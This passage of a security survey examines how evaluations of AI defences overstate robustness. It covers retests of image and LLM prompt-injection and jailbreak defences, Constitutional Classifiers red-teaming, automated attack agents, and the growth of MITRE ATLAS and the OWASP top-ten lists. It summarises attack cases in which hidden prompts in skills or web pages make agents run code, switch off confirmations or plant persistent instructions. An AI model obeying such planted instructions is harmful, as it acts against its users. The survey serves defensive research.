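| Coarser encoding of pixels, plus adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
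| Scrambling the gradient on purpose, plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
| Combining models through error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| Combining deliberately diverse models | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blending each image with others | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Dropping and restoring pixels, plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 32% |
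| Detectors with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

The limits on how much the attacker could change an image differ somewhat between rows, so the table is a poor guide to which defence is best. In each row, however, the retesters used a limit at which the designers had claimed their defence was robust. *Adversarial training*, which appears in four of the rows, means training a model on altered images with their correct labels. The blending defence also ran on a model trained with a form of adversarial training, and that model scored 42.5% without blending.

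### Why known attacks overstate robustness

Suppose designers test a classifier with a set $K$ of known attacks, which is part of the larger set $T$ that the threat model allows. Write $\mathrm{acc}(a)$ for the classifier's accuracy under attack $a$. The designers report the worst accuracy they saw, and

$$\min_{a \in K} \mathrm{acc}(a) \;\ge\; \min_{a \in T} \mathrm{acc}(a).$$

Apart from sampling error, the reported figure is either right or too high. A test on natural images is different, because an unlucky sample can make the classifier look worse than it is.

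Even the lowest accuracy under any single attack in $K$ can overstate a classifier's robustness. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, each alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image leaves 0%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the most damaging attack for each image before averaging.

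Known attacks aren't a fair sample of the possible ones, because designers can keep adjusting a defence until it stops them. The defence may therefore do much worse against a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any given attack, it is possible to build a defence that stops it without being robust. Passing a test against known attacks is therefore at most a sanity check.

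Known attacks may also share accidental features. One of the ten detectors from 2017 used a statistical pattern to distinguish altered digits from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the pattern to the border of the images, which is nearly always blank in that dataset and which typical attacks disturbed. There was no detectable difference between altered and natural colour photographs. Another detector caught 99% of the images that simple attacks had altered. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that still wasn't designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images.

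When an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be bad. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a bad attack. One is that the attack sometimes fails even when it is allowed to change the image without limit. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers nevertheless began to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. It argues that the list is incomplete and can't settle whether a defence is strong or the attack on it was bad.

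*RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, handles this problem well. It claims robustness only against attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. The researchers also tried an adaptive method, but in most configurations the automated attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They did not count this in the defence's favour, because a failed search isn't evidence of robustness.

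Stronger attacks don't fix every flawed test, though. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines guardrails, which are filters around a language model. With the same attack, prompts and judge, one guardrail showed a significant benefit in either three of four comparisons or none, depending on which text the testers let it read during scoring.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that research on language models then repeated many of the early mistakes. They write that designers again tested against fixed collections of old attacks, or against automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce material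 its developer wants it to refuse.

The designers of most of the twelve defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. In the retest, attacks on most of the twelve succeeded more than 90% of the time.

| Approach | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on example attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
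| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90%, but 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check | MELON, Data Sentinel | 76–95% for MELON; every case for Data Sentinel |

On the same benchmark, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of known attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

An automated search with no information about how MELON works succeeded 76% of the time by trying variations and keeping what worked. Full knowledge of the defence raised the success rate to 95%. Most of the attacker's success against MELON therefore came from repeated attempts with feedback, so a defender who keeps the design secret but allows unlimited attempts may not be much safer.

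People were still better attackers than programs. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition in which more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. The automated search attempted a subset of these scenarios and succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it sets one program against the best efforts of a crowd.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how many resources that would take. In the best-response model's terms, they assumed that the attacker's costs hardly mattered. Their results therefore don't show that a defence is useless against an attacker with little time or money, and Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can be worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

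### Retests and replies in 2026

Later work supports the general finding, but the figures vary more widely. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested against indirect prompt injection, each more than half of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between known and adaptive attacks. Averaged over the defences it examined on a small Qwen model, the best known attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The gap was 11.5 percentage points on a Llama model, compared with 20.1 on the Qwen model.

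Three of the defences in that comparison, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, were also in the 2025 retest, where Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against them between 71% and 96% of the time. In the newer study, adaptive attacks on the strongest defences succeeded at most 50% of the time. The studies used different models and attackers, and the newer attacks may just have been weaker, so the lower rate isn't good evidence that the defences work better than Nasr and colleagues thought.

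*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) finds the same problem in ADS, a defence against model theft that alters a model's outputs to make them less useful for training a copy. ADS was originally tested against an attacker who used the outputs unchanged. An attacker who first did some simple tidying of the outputs, without any extra access, recovered much of the benefit that the defence had appeared to remove.

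*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences against an automated attacker, which made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent random draws, the leak rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But an adaptive search is not a random sample, so the true rate for a cleverer attacker could be higher. The task also suits a filter unusually well, because the defender knows exactly which strings must not get out.

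Other defences restrict the actions a model can take without changing the model itself. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes their ability to survive a strong adaptive attack as an open question, and proposes a test with 97 tasks and 629 security cases against an attacker who knows the rules. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that defences for agents that browse the web have also had only limited adaptive testing. The poor record of defences inside or around the model is therefore not enough evidence that these would fail too.

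### Defences that kept some of their strength

Adversarial training did better than any other defence in the 2018 retest. A version by Madry and colleagues searches for the most damaging alterations throughout training instead of preparing a fixed set beforehand. Athalye and colleagues could reduce its accuracy only to 47%, which was consistent with its designers' claims. An undefended model fell to about 0% under the same limit on alterations. The designers of a related method had claimed only 16% accuracy, and the retest found 15%. The two figures were close because the designers had already tested the method against a strong attack.

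Adding another defence to adversarial training often lowered accuracy under attack. With the coarser pixel encoding in the table, accuracy was 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same with the scrambled gradient and with dropped pixels. They think the usual reason is that the added component weakens the attacks used in training, so the model is never trained against stronger ones.

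*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in tests, but notes that it is harder to apply to larger models, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and doesn't carry over to other threat models. For example, a classifier trained to resist faint changes to every pixel may do badly when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a language-model defence that makes attackers work harder. They are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacked it further and found two families of attack that worked because it judged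 prompts and answers separately. They replaced it with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each answer together with the prompt that led to it, and then with a two-stage version that needs less computation.

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one strategy that works on most questions in a field. The testers had eight target questions, and a strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

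| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. If the exchange classifier were as vulnerable as the 2025 design, testers would still find two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities in it about a quarter of the time. The testers' hours also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to defeat. Four strategies got answers to all eight questions under the 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one did so under the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage version took an average of 33 hours to find.

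Successful attackers also got worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to difficult science questions, on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Its score dropped to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The gap suggests, as the researchers acknowledge, that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic's final system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a strategy that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is impressive, but it doesn't prove that no such strategy exists. Testers in the paid programme had found none for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. All of these figures also come from Anthropic's tests of its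 own product. They support the claim that a defence can make attacks substantially harder.

### AI systems that search for attacks

Those costs depend partly on how much skilled labour an attack takes. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues were confident that adaptive attacks could not be automated. They compared their results with those of AutoAttack, then the leading automated tool, on the four defences that both had attacked. AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that they had broken completely by hand.

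That confidence now looks too strong. The attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* was a system built on a language model. It generated attacks, evaluated the results and revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Against default safety settings, it extracted every secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds. It also extracted every secret from Claude Sonnet 4.6, though this took longer.

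*Claudini* (2026) automated the design of attack algorithms. The researchers gave AI agents a library of existing attacks, the results of earlier tests and a way to score new methods under a fixed computing budget. The agents then worked without human help, building on their own earlier attempts. Their best algorithms clearly outperformed more than 30 existing ones at both jailbreaking and prompt injection. An attacker using them would get more successes for the same money, not counting the cost of the agents' search. But the algorithms need access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

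Defenders can run the same searches before they release anything, and *Claudini* recommends them as the minimum standard for testing a defence. Making attacks easier to discover will therefore not necessarily favour attackers. But defenders can less safely assume that an attack will stay rare because few people have the expertise to develop it.

The agents were less inventive than their scores might suggest. They rarely produced new ideas, and most of those were ways to restart a stalled search. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) similarly reports that an attacking model rewarded only for success produced less varied attacks as it improved. Changes in attack length accounted for part of the decline, and the study used only one attacking model and one defending model, so human attackers may well behave differently. Still, the ten-mode example would lead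 us to expect such a decline, since an attacker who has found something that works gains nothing from variety.

### New instances or new entries?

Nearly all the attacks in these experiments fall under entries that already existed. If the hospital with the X-ray classifier had been using one of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner's results would have been a good reason to raise the detection rating for doctored scans. The hospital would not have needed a new row, because its sheet already covered doctored scans and only the control had failed.

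The researchers' own accounts are mostly consistent with this. Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools to get past the thirteen image defences. Nasr and colleagues also used existing ideas, and found that the same types of attack worked on a model with or without the defensive instructions in its prompt. Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques in 2018, which is some evidence that defences lead attackers to invent new techniques. But these were new ways of finding adversarial examples, and adversarial training remained as suitable a control as before.

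The attacks on the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers are a harder case. They led to a new control, reading the answer together with the prompt, which an engineer working only from an entry for jailbreaks might not have thought of. A maintainer who judges entries by whether they lead to a suitable control could reasonably add a sub-technique for these attacks.

However, these experiments were unlikely to produce many new entries. The retesters generally kept to the threat model for which the designers had claimed robustness, because an attack outside it would not have refuted the claim. This fixed the attacker's aim and access in advance. A real attacker who can't get the hospital's classifier to misread a scan can copy it instead, or try an attack that nobody has listed. The retests are strong evidence that attackers can keep finding new instances, but they can't be used to estimate how often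 someone will find an attack that needs a new entry.

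## How has MITRE ATLAS grown since 2021?

MITRE ATLAS listed 30 techniques in June 2021 and 101 in May 2026. ATLAS covers every stage of an attack on any AI system, so its release history is a better place than the retests to look for attacks that needed a new entry. MITRE has also reorganised the list, so the totals alone don't show how many new attacks were added.

### Totals by release

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue that CyberDefenders dates to 23 October 2020. It followed the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021, with a website and 13 case studies, each of which describes one attack and matches its steps to techniques.

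In one case study, Microsoft's own security testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud-computing resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy got wrong, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The attack involved both model theft and evasion. The date of an entry may be years after the attack, because some case studies cover incidents much older than the list. One covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from its users in 2016.

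| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| v2.2.0 | October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 15 |
| v3.0.0 | March 2022 | 12 | 33 | 17 | – | 15 |
| v5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| v5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

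The first four rows come from MITRE's release notes: *June 2021* (2021), *October 2021* (2021), *March 2022* (2022) and *Updates* (2025). A dash means the notes give no figure. The November 2025 totals come from the security vendor Vectra AI's guide *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog.

*MITRE ATLAS — Adversarial ML* (2026), an extract from MITRE's data file, confirms the 16 tactics and 101 techniques for May 2026. CyberDefenders reports the 57 case studies and about 170 techniques and sub-techniques combined. The figure of 35 mitigations comes from a guide that the training company EC-Council (2026) published on 19 August. EC-Council's other totals match those for May, so either ATLAS had not grown over the summer or the guide relied on the May release.

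Techniques and sub-techniques together rose from 47 in June 2021 to about 170, a factor of 3.6. EC-Council writes of "170 techniques" without mentioning that this includes sub-techniques. Comparing that figure with the 30 techniques of June 2021, which exclude sub-techniques, would make the growth look nearly sixfold.

ATLAS has grown unevenly. The number of techniques took three and a half years to double from 33 to 66, which is less than one new technique a month. It then rose by 35 in eight months, or more than four a month. Just over half of those 35 came in a single release, v5.1.0.

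The table has no entries between March 2022 and September 2025, so it doesn't show when most of the doubling happened. Inside Cybersecurity put the list at "over 50 known tactics and techniques" in November 2023. That figure probably excludes sub-techniques, since tactics, techniques and sub-techniques already totaled 62 in March 2022. Subtracting 12 or so tactics leaves about 40 techniques, which suggests that most of the doubling came after 2023, though this is a rough inference from a rounded number.

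New case studies don't always bring new techniques. Between June and October 2021, MITRE added two case studies, one on backdoors in mobile apps and one on attacks that confuse anti-malware neural networks, but no techniques or sub-techniques. MITRE could describe both attacks with entries it already had.

### The disputed total for early 2026

Guides to ATLAS disagree about which release had 84 techniques. *MITRE ATLAS: the adversarial threat matrix for AI systems* (2026) gives the same totals as the table's November 2025 row, but for v5.4.0, from February 2026. Vectra AI gives those totals for v5.1.0 and reports that v5.4.0 added more techniques, including "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool". Both could be right only if MITRE had removed as many entries as it added.

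The case study numbers suggest that Vectra AI is right. MITRE numbers case studies from zero, so when the newest was AML.CS0014 in October 2021, the total was 15. By 9 February 2026 the numbers had reached AML.CS0051, which means 52 case studies if MITRE skipped no numbers and withdrew no case studies. A total of 42 on that date would require ten missing numbers. The numbers also fit a total of 42 in November, because the next case study would then be AML.CS0042, and Vectra AI reports that MITRE added one with that number in late 2025.

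So the 84 techniques and 42 case studies almost certainly belong to v5.1.0. The February release must have had more case studies and probably more techniques, but its exact totals are unclear. The confusion may have started with Vectra AI's guide, which also places the rise from 33 to 42 case studies "between October 2025 and February 2026". Another summary, *MITRE ATLAS*, says that its version numbers and counts come mainly from Vectra AI and need checking against MITRE's own site.

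### How an attack gets into ATLAS

In March 2022, MITRE added a website form that turns an outsider's description of an attack into a case-study file. The contributor emails the file to the ATLAS team, which reviews it and replies with feedback. MITRE asked for reports of attacks that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system in production or commercial use. It also asked contributors to follow responsible-disclosure practice and make sure they had permission to share the information.

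These conditions would exclude an attack that a researcher had tried only on a model built for the experiment. They apply to case studies, however, and a technique can enter the list on weaker evidence. Since September 2025, MITRE's data file has given each technique one of three maturity labels:

| Label | Evidence that the technique works |
| --- | --- |
| Feasible | It has worked in a research or academic setting. |
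| Demonstrated | It has worked in a security test or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. |
| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system. |

The total of 101 can therefore include techniques that no criminal has ever used. Counting only realized techniques would better measure what attackers do, since the number of feasible ones depends partly on how much researchers publish. The label "realized" describes a technique in general, so a hospital can't infer from it that anyone has attacked a system like its own. Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS website now has a maturity filter and new procedures for proposing techniques and mitigations as well as case studies.

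MITRE also collects reports that it doesn't publish in full. In September 2024 it opened a portal where trusted contributors can exchange anonymised data about incidents. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the portal and compares it to ASIAS, MITRE's system for sharing aviation data. Companies are probably more willing to report attacks privately, but this means MITRE and its partners may know of attacks that the public list doesn't yet cover.

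Other entries come from ATT&CK, including 14 tactics and several techniques imported in the June 2021 release. Colter and colleagues explain that MITRE now updates ATLAS when a new version of ATT&CK comes out.

### The additions of 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, MITRE and Microsoft expanded ATLAS to cover attacks on generative AI. MITRE (2023) based the new entries on incidents that users or security researchers had discovered that year. One involved MathGPT, an application that used the language model GPT-3 to answer mathematics questions. An outsider used prompt injection to gain access to the host system's environment variables and the application's GPT-3 key, and could have used the key to run up charges on the application's account. In another, PoisonGPT, researchers altered a model so that it stated false facts, then uploaded it to the largest public collection of models.

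The September 2024 update added four techniques. Two concern hallucinations, which are things a language model makes up. An attacker can look for a name that a model tends to invent, such as that of a nonexistent software package, and publish something harmful under it. The other two were "Erode Database Integrity" and acquiring internet domains for use in an attack, which is a variant of an existing technique.

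The same update included ShadowRay, a case study of an attack by unknown criminals on users of Ray, a software framework for running AI workloads. The attackers could submit jobs to other people's machines because one of Ray's interfaces didn't check who was authorised to use it. Security scans missed the problem because people still disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Over seven months, the attackers stole data and computing power, and one estimate put the cost to users at almost $1 billion.

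Colter and colleagues also describe attacks that needed no new ATLAS entry. In one, researchers recovered more than 10,000 pieces of training data from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries. They then separated real training data from hallucinations using a membership-inference attack, which tests whether a model saw a given item in training. ATLAS already had an entry for membership inference. The partners also filed one person's repeated jailbreaks of new models under the existing jailbreak entry.

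The September 2025 release focused on AI agents. MITRE developed the new entries with the security company Zenity. They cover attacks such as planting false information in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and using its tools to send data out. Vectra AI counts 14 new techniques, but MITRE's notes list 15 additions, made up of seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. The headline number for an update can therefore be about twice the number of new techniques when sub-techniques are excluded.

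Two later case studies show how varied the entries are. In one, published in November 2025, attackers got past the face checks that banks and cryptocurrency platforms use to verify new customers. They collected information about their targets from social media, created fake video with face-swapping software, and fed it to the app through a virtual camera. The other is SesameOp (AML.CS0042), a backdoor whose operators sent it commands through the interface of an AI assistant service, where the traffic looked like normal use. ATLAS has a new technique entry for this, "AI Service API".

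### Monthly releases and the OpenClaw report

MITRE lists 18 updates to ATLAS between June 2021 and October 2025, an average of one every three months, with a seven-month gap in 2024. Some of these updates changed little. According to Cunningham and Dotter, ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases, and the latest one in the table, 2026.05, is named for its year and month. More frequent releases shorten the wait between a report of an attack and its entry on the list, but they don't by themselves mean that attackers are inventing more techniques.

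MITRE also started publishing rapid-response reports, in which it investigates a major event without waiting for the next scheduled release. MITRE (2026) devoted the first, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation*, to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks across a user's systems without continuous supervision. The report covers four attacks from 25 January to 3 February 2026 and appeared on 9 February. It gave each attack its own case study:

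| Case study | What researchers found or demonstrated |
| --- | --- |
| AML.CS0048 | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet. Through one, an outsider could read the passwords for connected services and take over the agent's isolated environment. |
| AML.CS0049 | An add-on, or "skill", from a public registry contained a hidden prompt that made the agent run the attacker's code. |
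| AML.CS0050 | One click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the user's computer. |
| AML.CS0051 | A web page with hidden instructions made the agent run a script. The script planted lasting instructions in the agent's later prompts, so the attacker could keep sending commands. |

Security researchers were behind all four. The poisoned skill was a proof of concept, although it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour after the researchers exploited flaws that made it look trustworthy. These case studies are good evidence that the attacks work on a product people use, but not that criminals were already using them against OpenClaw.

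MITRE reported "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw", but the same paragraph describes all the techniques as demonstrated or realized elsewhere. MITRE probably meant that the seven were new to ATLAS, but the report doesn't identify them. At least six of the 14 techniques in its table were already in ATLAS by September 2025, including prompt injection, changing an agent's configuration and poisoning its memory. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, emphasises that the report can also be used to find the few techniques that many of the attacks depend on.

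The table in MITRE's report also lists mitigations. A few recur, such as guardrails on the model, which appear against six of the 14 techniques. Three techniques have only a note that MITRE is still investigating: malicious links, escape from the agent's isolated environment to the host computer, and changes to the agent's configuration. The last had been on the list since September 2025, but an engineer who consulted the report in February would still have found no control for it.

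Across the whole list, the number of techniques has grown by 35 since September 2025, and the number of mitigations by nine. This doesn't necessarily mean that defenders are falling behind, because one mitigation can apply to many techniques.

Cunningham and Dotter say the latest phase of MITRE's partnership with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS. Much of the recent growth therefore came from one project.

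### Renamed and removed entries

MITRE sometimes broadens an existing entry, which doesn't add to the count. In September 2025 it renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Plugins were an early way of connecting a chatbot to other services, and agents now use a much wider range of tools. An engineer who had already dealt with the old entry would need to review it again.

ATLAS also replaced "ML" with "AI" throughout the list. Vectra AI's guide still uses older names such as "Evade ML Model" and "Denial of ML Service", which are "Evade AI Model" and "Denial of AI Service" in the May 2026 data. Someone comparing two releases by name alone would count each renamed technique as one withdrawal and one addition.

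MITRE's notes for the first four releases in the table mention no merged or withdrawn techniques, but the totals can't rule these out because they show only the net change. In the March 2022 release, for instance, the number of techniques rose by three, and MITRE also rewrote the entries it had taken from ATT&CK, giving them ATLAS numbers and descriptions specific to machine learning.

That release also cut the number of tactics from 16 to 12. The number rose to 14 by March 2025, according to Cyber Compliance Watch, and then to 15 and 16 later that year. Vectra AI identifies the sixteenth as Command and Control. This may be wrong, because its own table has only 15 tactics and omits Lateral Movement, which is in CyberDefenders' list for May 2026.

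Whichever came last, neither tactic was really new. ATT&CK's main matrix has 14 tactics, and the June 2021 release of ATLAS had imported 14, so it presumably included both. CyberDefenders describes today's 16 as 14 tactics from ATT&CK and two of ATLAS's own, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. These are very probably the same 16 that the list started with, under slightly different names. The number of techniques more than tripled in those five years, while MITRE added no tactic that wasn't there in 2021.

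## How have the OWASP top-ten lists for language-model applications changed?

Unlike ATLAS, OWASP's top ten for language-model applications has a fixed length, so any growth over its three editions appears in what the entries cover or in other lists.

### The editions of 2023, 2025 and 2026

OWASP published the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026. The table lists each risk under its latest name, with its rank in each edition.

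| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Widened in 2026 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Covers much of the old plugin entry |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Widened in 2026 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | "Training data poisoning" in 2023; widened in 2026 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | "Model denial of service" in 2023; took in model theft in 2025 |
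| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | "Overreliance" in 2023 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 | Added in 2025 as "system prompt leakage"; renamed and widened in 2026 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | Added in 2025 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | "Insecure output handling" in 2023; widened in 2026 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – | Lost its entry in 2025 |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – | Merged into unbounded consumption in 2025 |

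*Excessive agency* means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires. *Improper output handling* means passing a model's output unchecked to another program, such as a browser that will run any code the output contains. *Unbounded consumption* means letting users run up unlimited computing costs.

Only two entries are new since 2023, both added in the 2025 edition. The first concerns the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which users don't normally see. The second concerns systems that look up documents for a model. They convert each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve those whose numbers are closest to the question's. An attacker can plant a document for the system to retrieve. According to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, when several customers share one store, an attacker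 may also be able to infer what is in another customer's documents despite authentication controls.

It's debatable whether these were new risks or new headings for old ones. The practitioner rharang, who had worked on the first edition, argued in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* that OWASP could have divided the embedding entry among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain. That seems right for planted documents, which are a form of indirect prompt injection if they contain instructions. It is less convincing for stores shared between customers, because an engineer working from the 2023 entry on excessive agency would have restricted what the model could do but might not have thought to keep customers' embeddings apart.

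System prompt leakage is less clearly new, since the 2023 list already covered disclosure of sensitive information. rharang also thought the name was misleading, because the real danger is that developers believe the prompt is secret and put passwords or security rules in it. The 2026 name, hidden context exposure, covers everything in the model's input that the user isn't shown, including tool descriptions and retrieved company policies. OWASP now advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it.

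The two entries disappeared for different reasons. Agents' tools replaced plugins, as they did in ATLAS. The 2025 entry for excessive agency recommends narrow scope and few permissions for tools and plugins, so an engineer could still find suitable controls there.

Model theft fits less well in its new category, "unbounded consumption." Limiting queries helps against both theft and runaway costs, but a thief may not need many. The researchers who copied BigML's credit-risk model needed so few that most companies wouldn't notice them on their bill. An engineer who thinks of the category as a cost problem could easily miss this kind of theft.

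All ten categories from the 2025 list remain in the 2026 list, but eight changed rank. Excessive agency rose three places, unbounded consumption four and misinformation two, while improper output handling fell five. These four moves account for all the changes in rank, because the other six categories kept the same order relative to one another.

OWASP nevertheless expanded the existing entries. Prompt injection now includes instructions that an attacker plants in a model's memory and that remain there after the session ends, as well as instructions hidden in images and audio. Data and model poisoning includes tampering with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Improper output handling now covers programs that automatically load links in a model's answer. The 2025 edition had already included one such attack, the leak through an image link, under prompt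 injection.

The security-testing company Citadelo (2026) reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the document grew from 46 pages to 122. The page counts exaggerate how much the entries grew, because the new edition also has an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. Invicti considers the appendix the most immediately useful structural change. But the mappings refer to fixed versions of the other frameworks, so they will miss whatever MITRE adds in its monthly releases.

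### Mistakes in accounts of the changes

Many guides to the lists get the changes wrong. Strategize Your Career's *AI Security* calls misinformation entirely new in 2025, although it replaced the earlier entry on overreliance. An online summary, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), counts excessive agency as new in 2025, although it was eighth in 2023. Invicti says excessive agency rose the most in 2026, but unbounded consumption rose further. Excessive agency has risen the most over all three editions, by five places.

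The entry numbers also cause confusion because their meanings change between editions. "LLM06" meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. SecurityElites' *OWASP Top 10 LLM Vulnerabilities 2026* uses the 2023 meaning. A team that copies these numbers into an FMEA worksheet should include the year, as OWASP does in "LLM06:2025".

### The second list, for agents

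OWASP released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), the list took more than a year to develop, with contributions from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, and its reviewers included people from the US standards agency NIST and the European Commission. Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, said agents had moved from experiments to real deployments and brought a different class of threats. He also said OWASP would keep updating the older list.

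In the 2026 edition, the project leads defined the boundary between the lists. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that the older list covers a model used as one component of an application. The agentic list applies once the model can call tools, remember things between sessions and affect other systems.

This nominally raised the number of entries from ten to twenty, but the lists overlap considerably. The agentic risks that OWASP highlighted include hijacking an agent's behaviour, misusing its tools, and abusing its identity and privileges. The usual way to hijack an agent is prompt injection, and the other two risks are close to excessive agency. OWASP connects prompt injection with six of the ten agentic categories, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The boundary between the lists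 is also somewhat unclear, because excessive agency is largely about tools yet ranks third on the list for models without them.

Some risks on the agentic list, such as insecure communication between agents, are harder to find on the older one. If one agent can pose as another, an engineer who has restricted each agent's permissions still needs a way to authenticate their messages, and nothing on the older list leads naturally to that control. The agentic list therefore partly extends the older one, but it also repeats several of its risks, so the two lists together cover fewer than twenty distinct risks.

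Other attacks on agents fit under old entries. Help Net Security describes a package called postmark-mcp, which connected agents to an outside service. Its publisher released fifteen harmless versions to build trust, then added one line of code that sent users' data elsewhere. This is a supply-chain attack, which already had an entry in the 2023 list. OWASP's 2025 report on agent security mainly described plausible threats, whereas the 2026 report cited published vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings or breaches for nearly every category.

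### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

Practitioners ranked the risks in earlier editions by vote. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records and used automatic classifiers to sort them by risk. The classifiers placed 6,639 of them (86%), and the rest had too little detail. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that this was the first time in three years that OWASP had enough data to influence the ranking.

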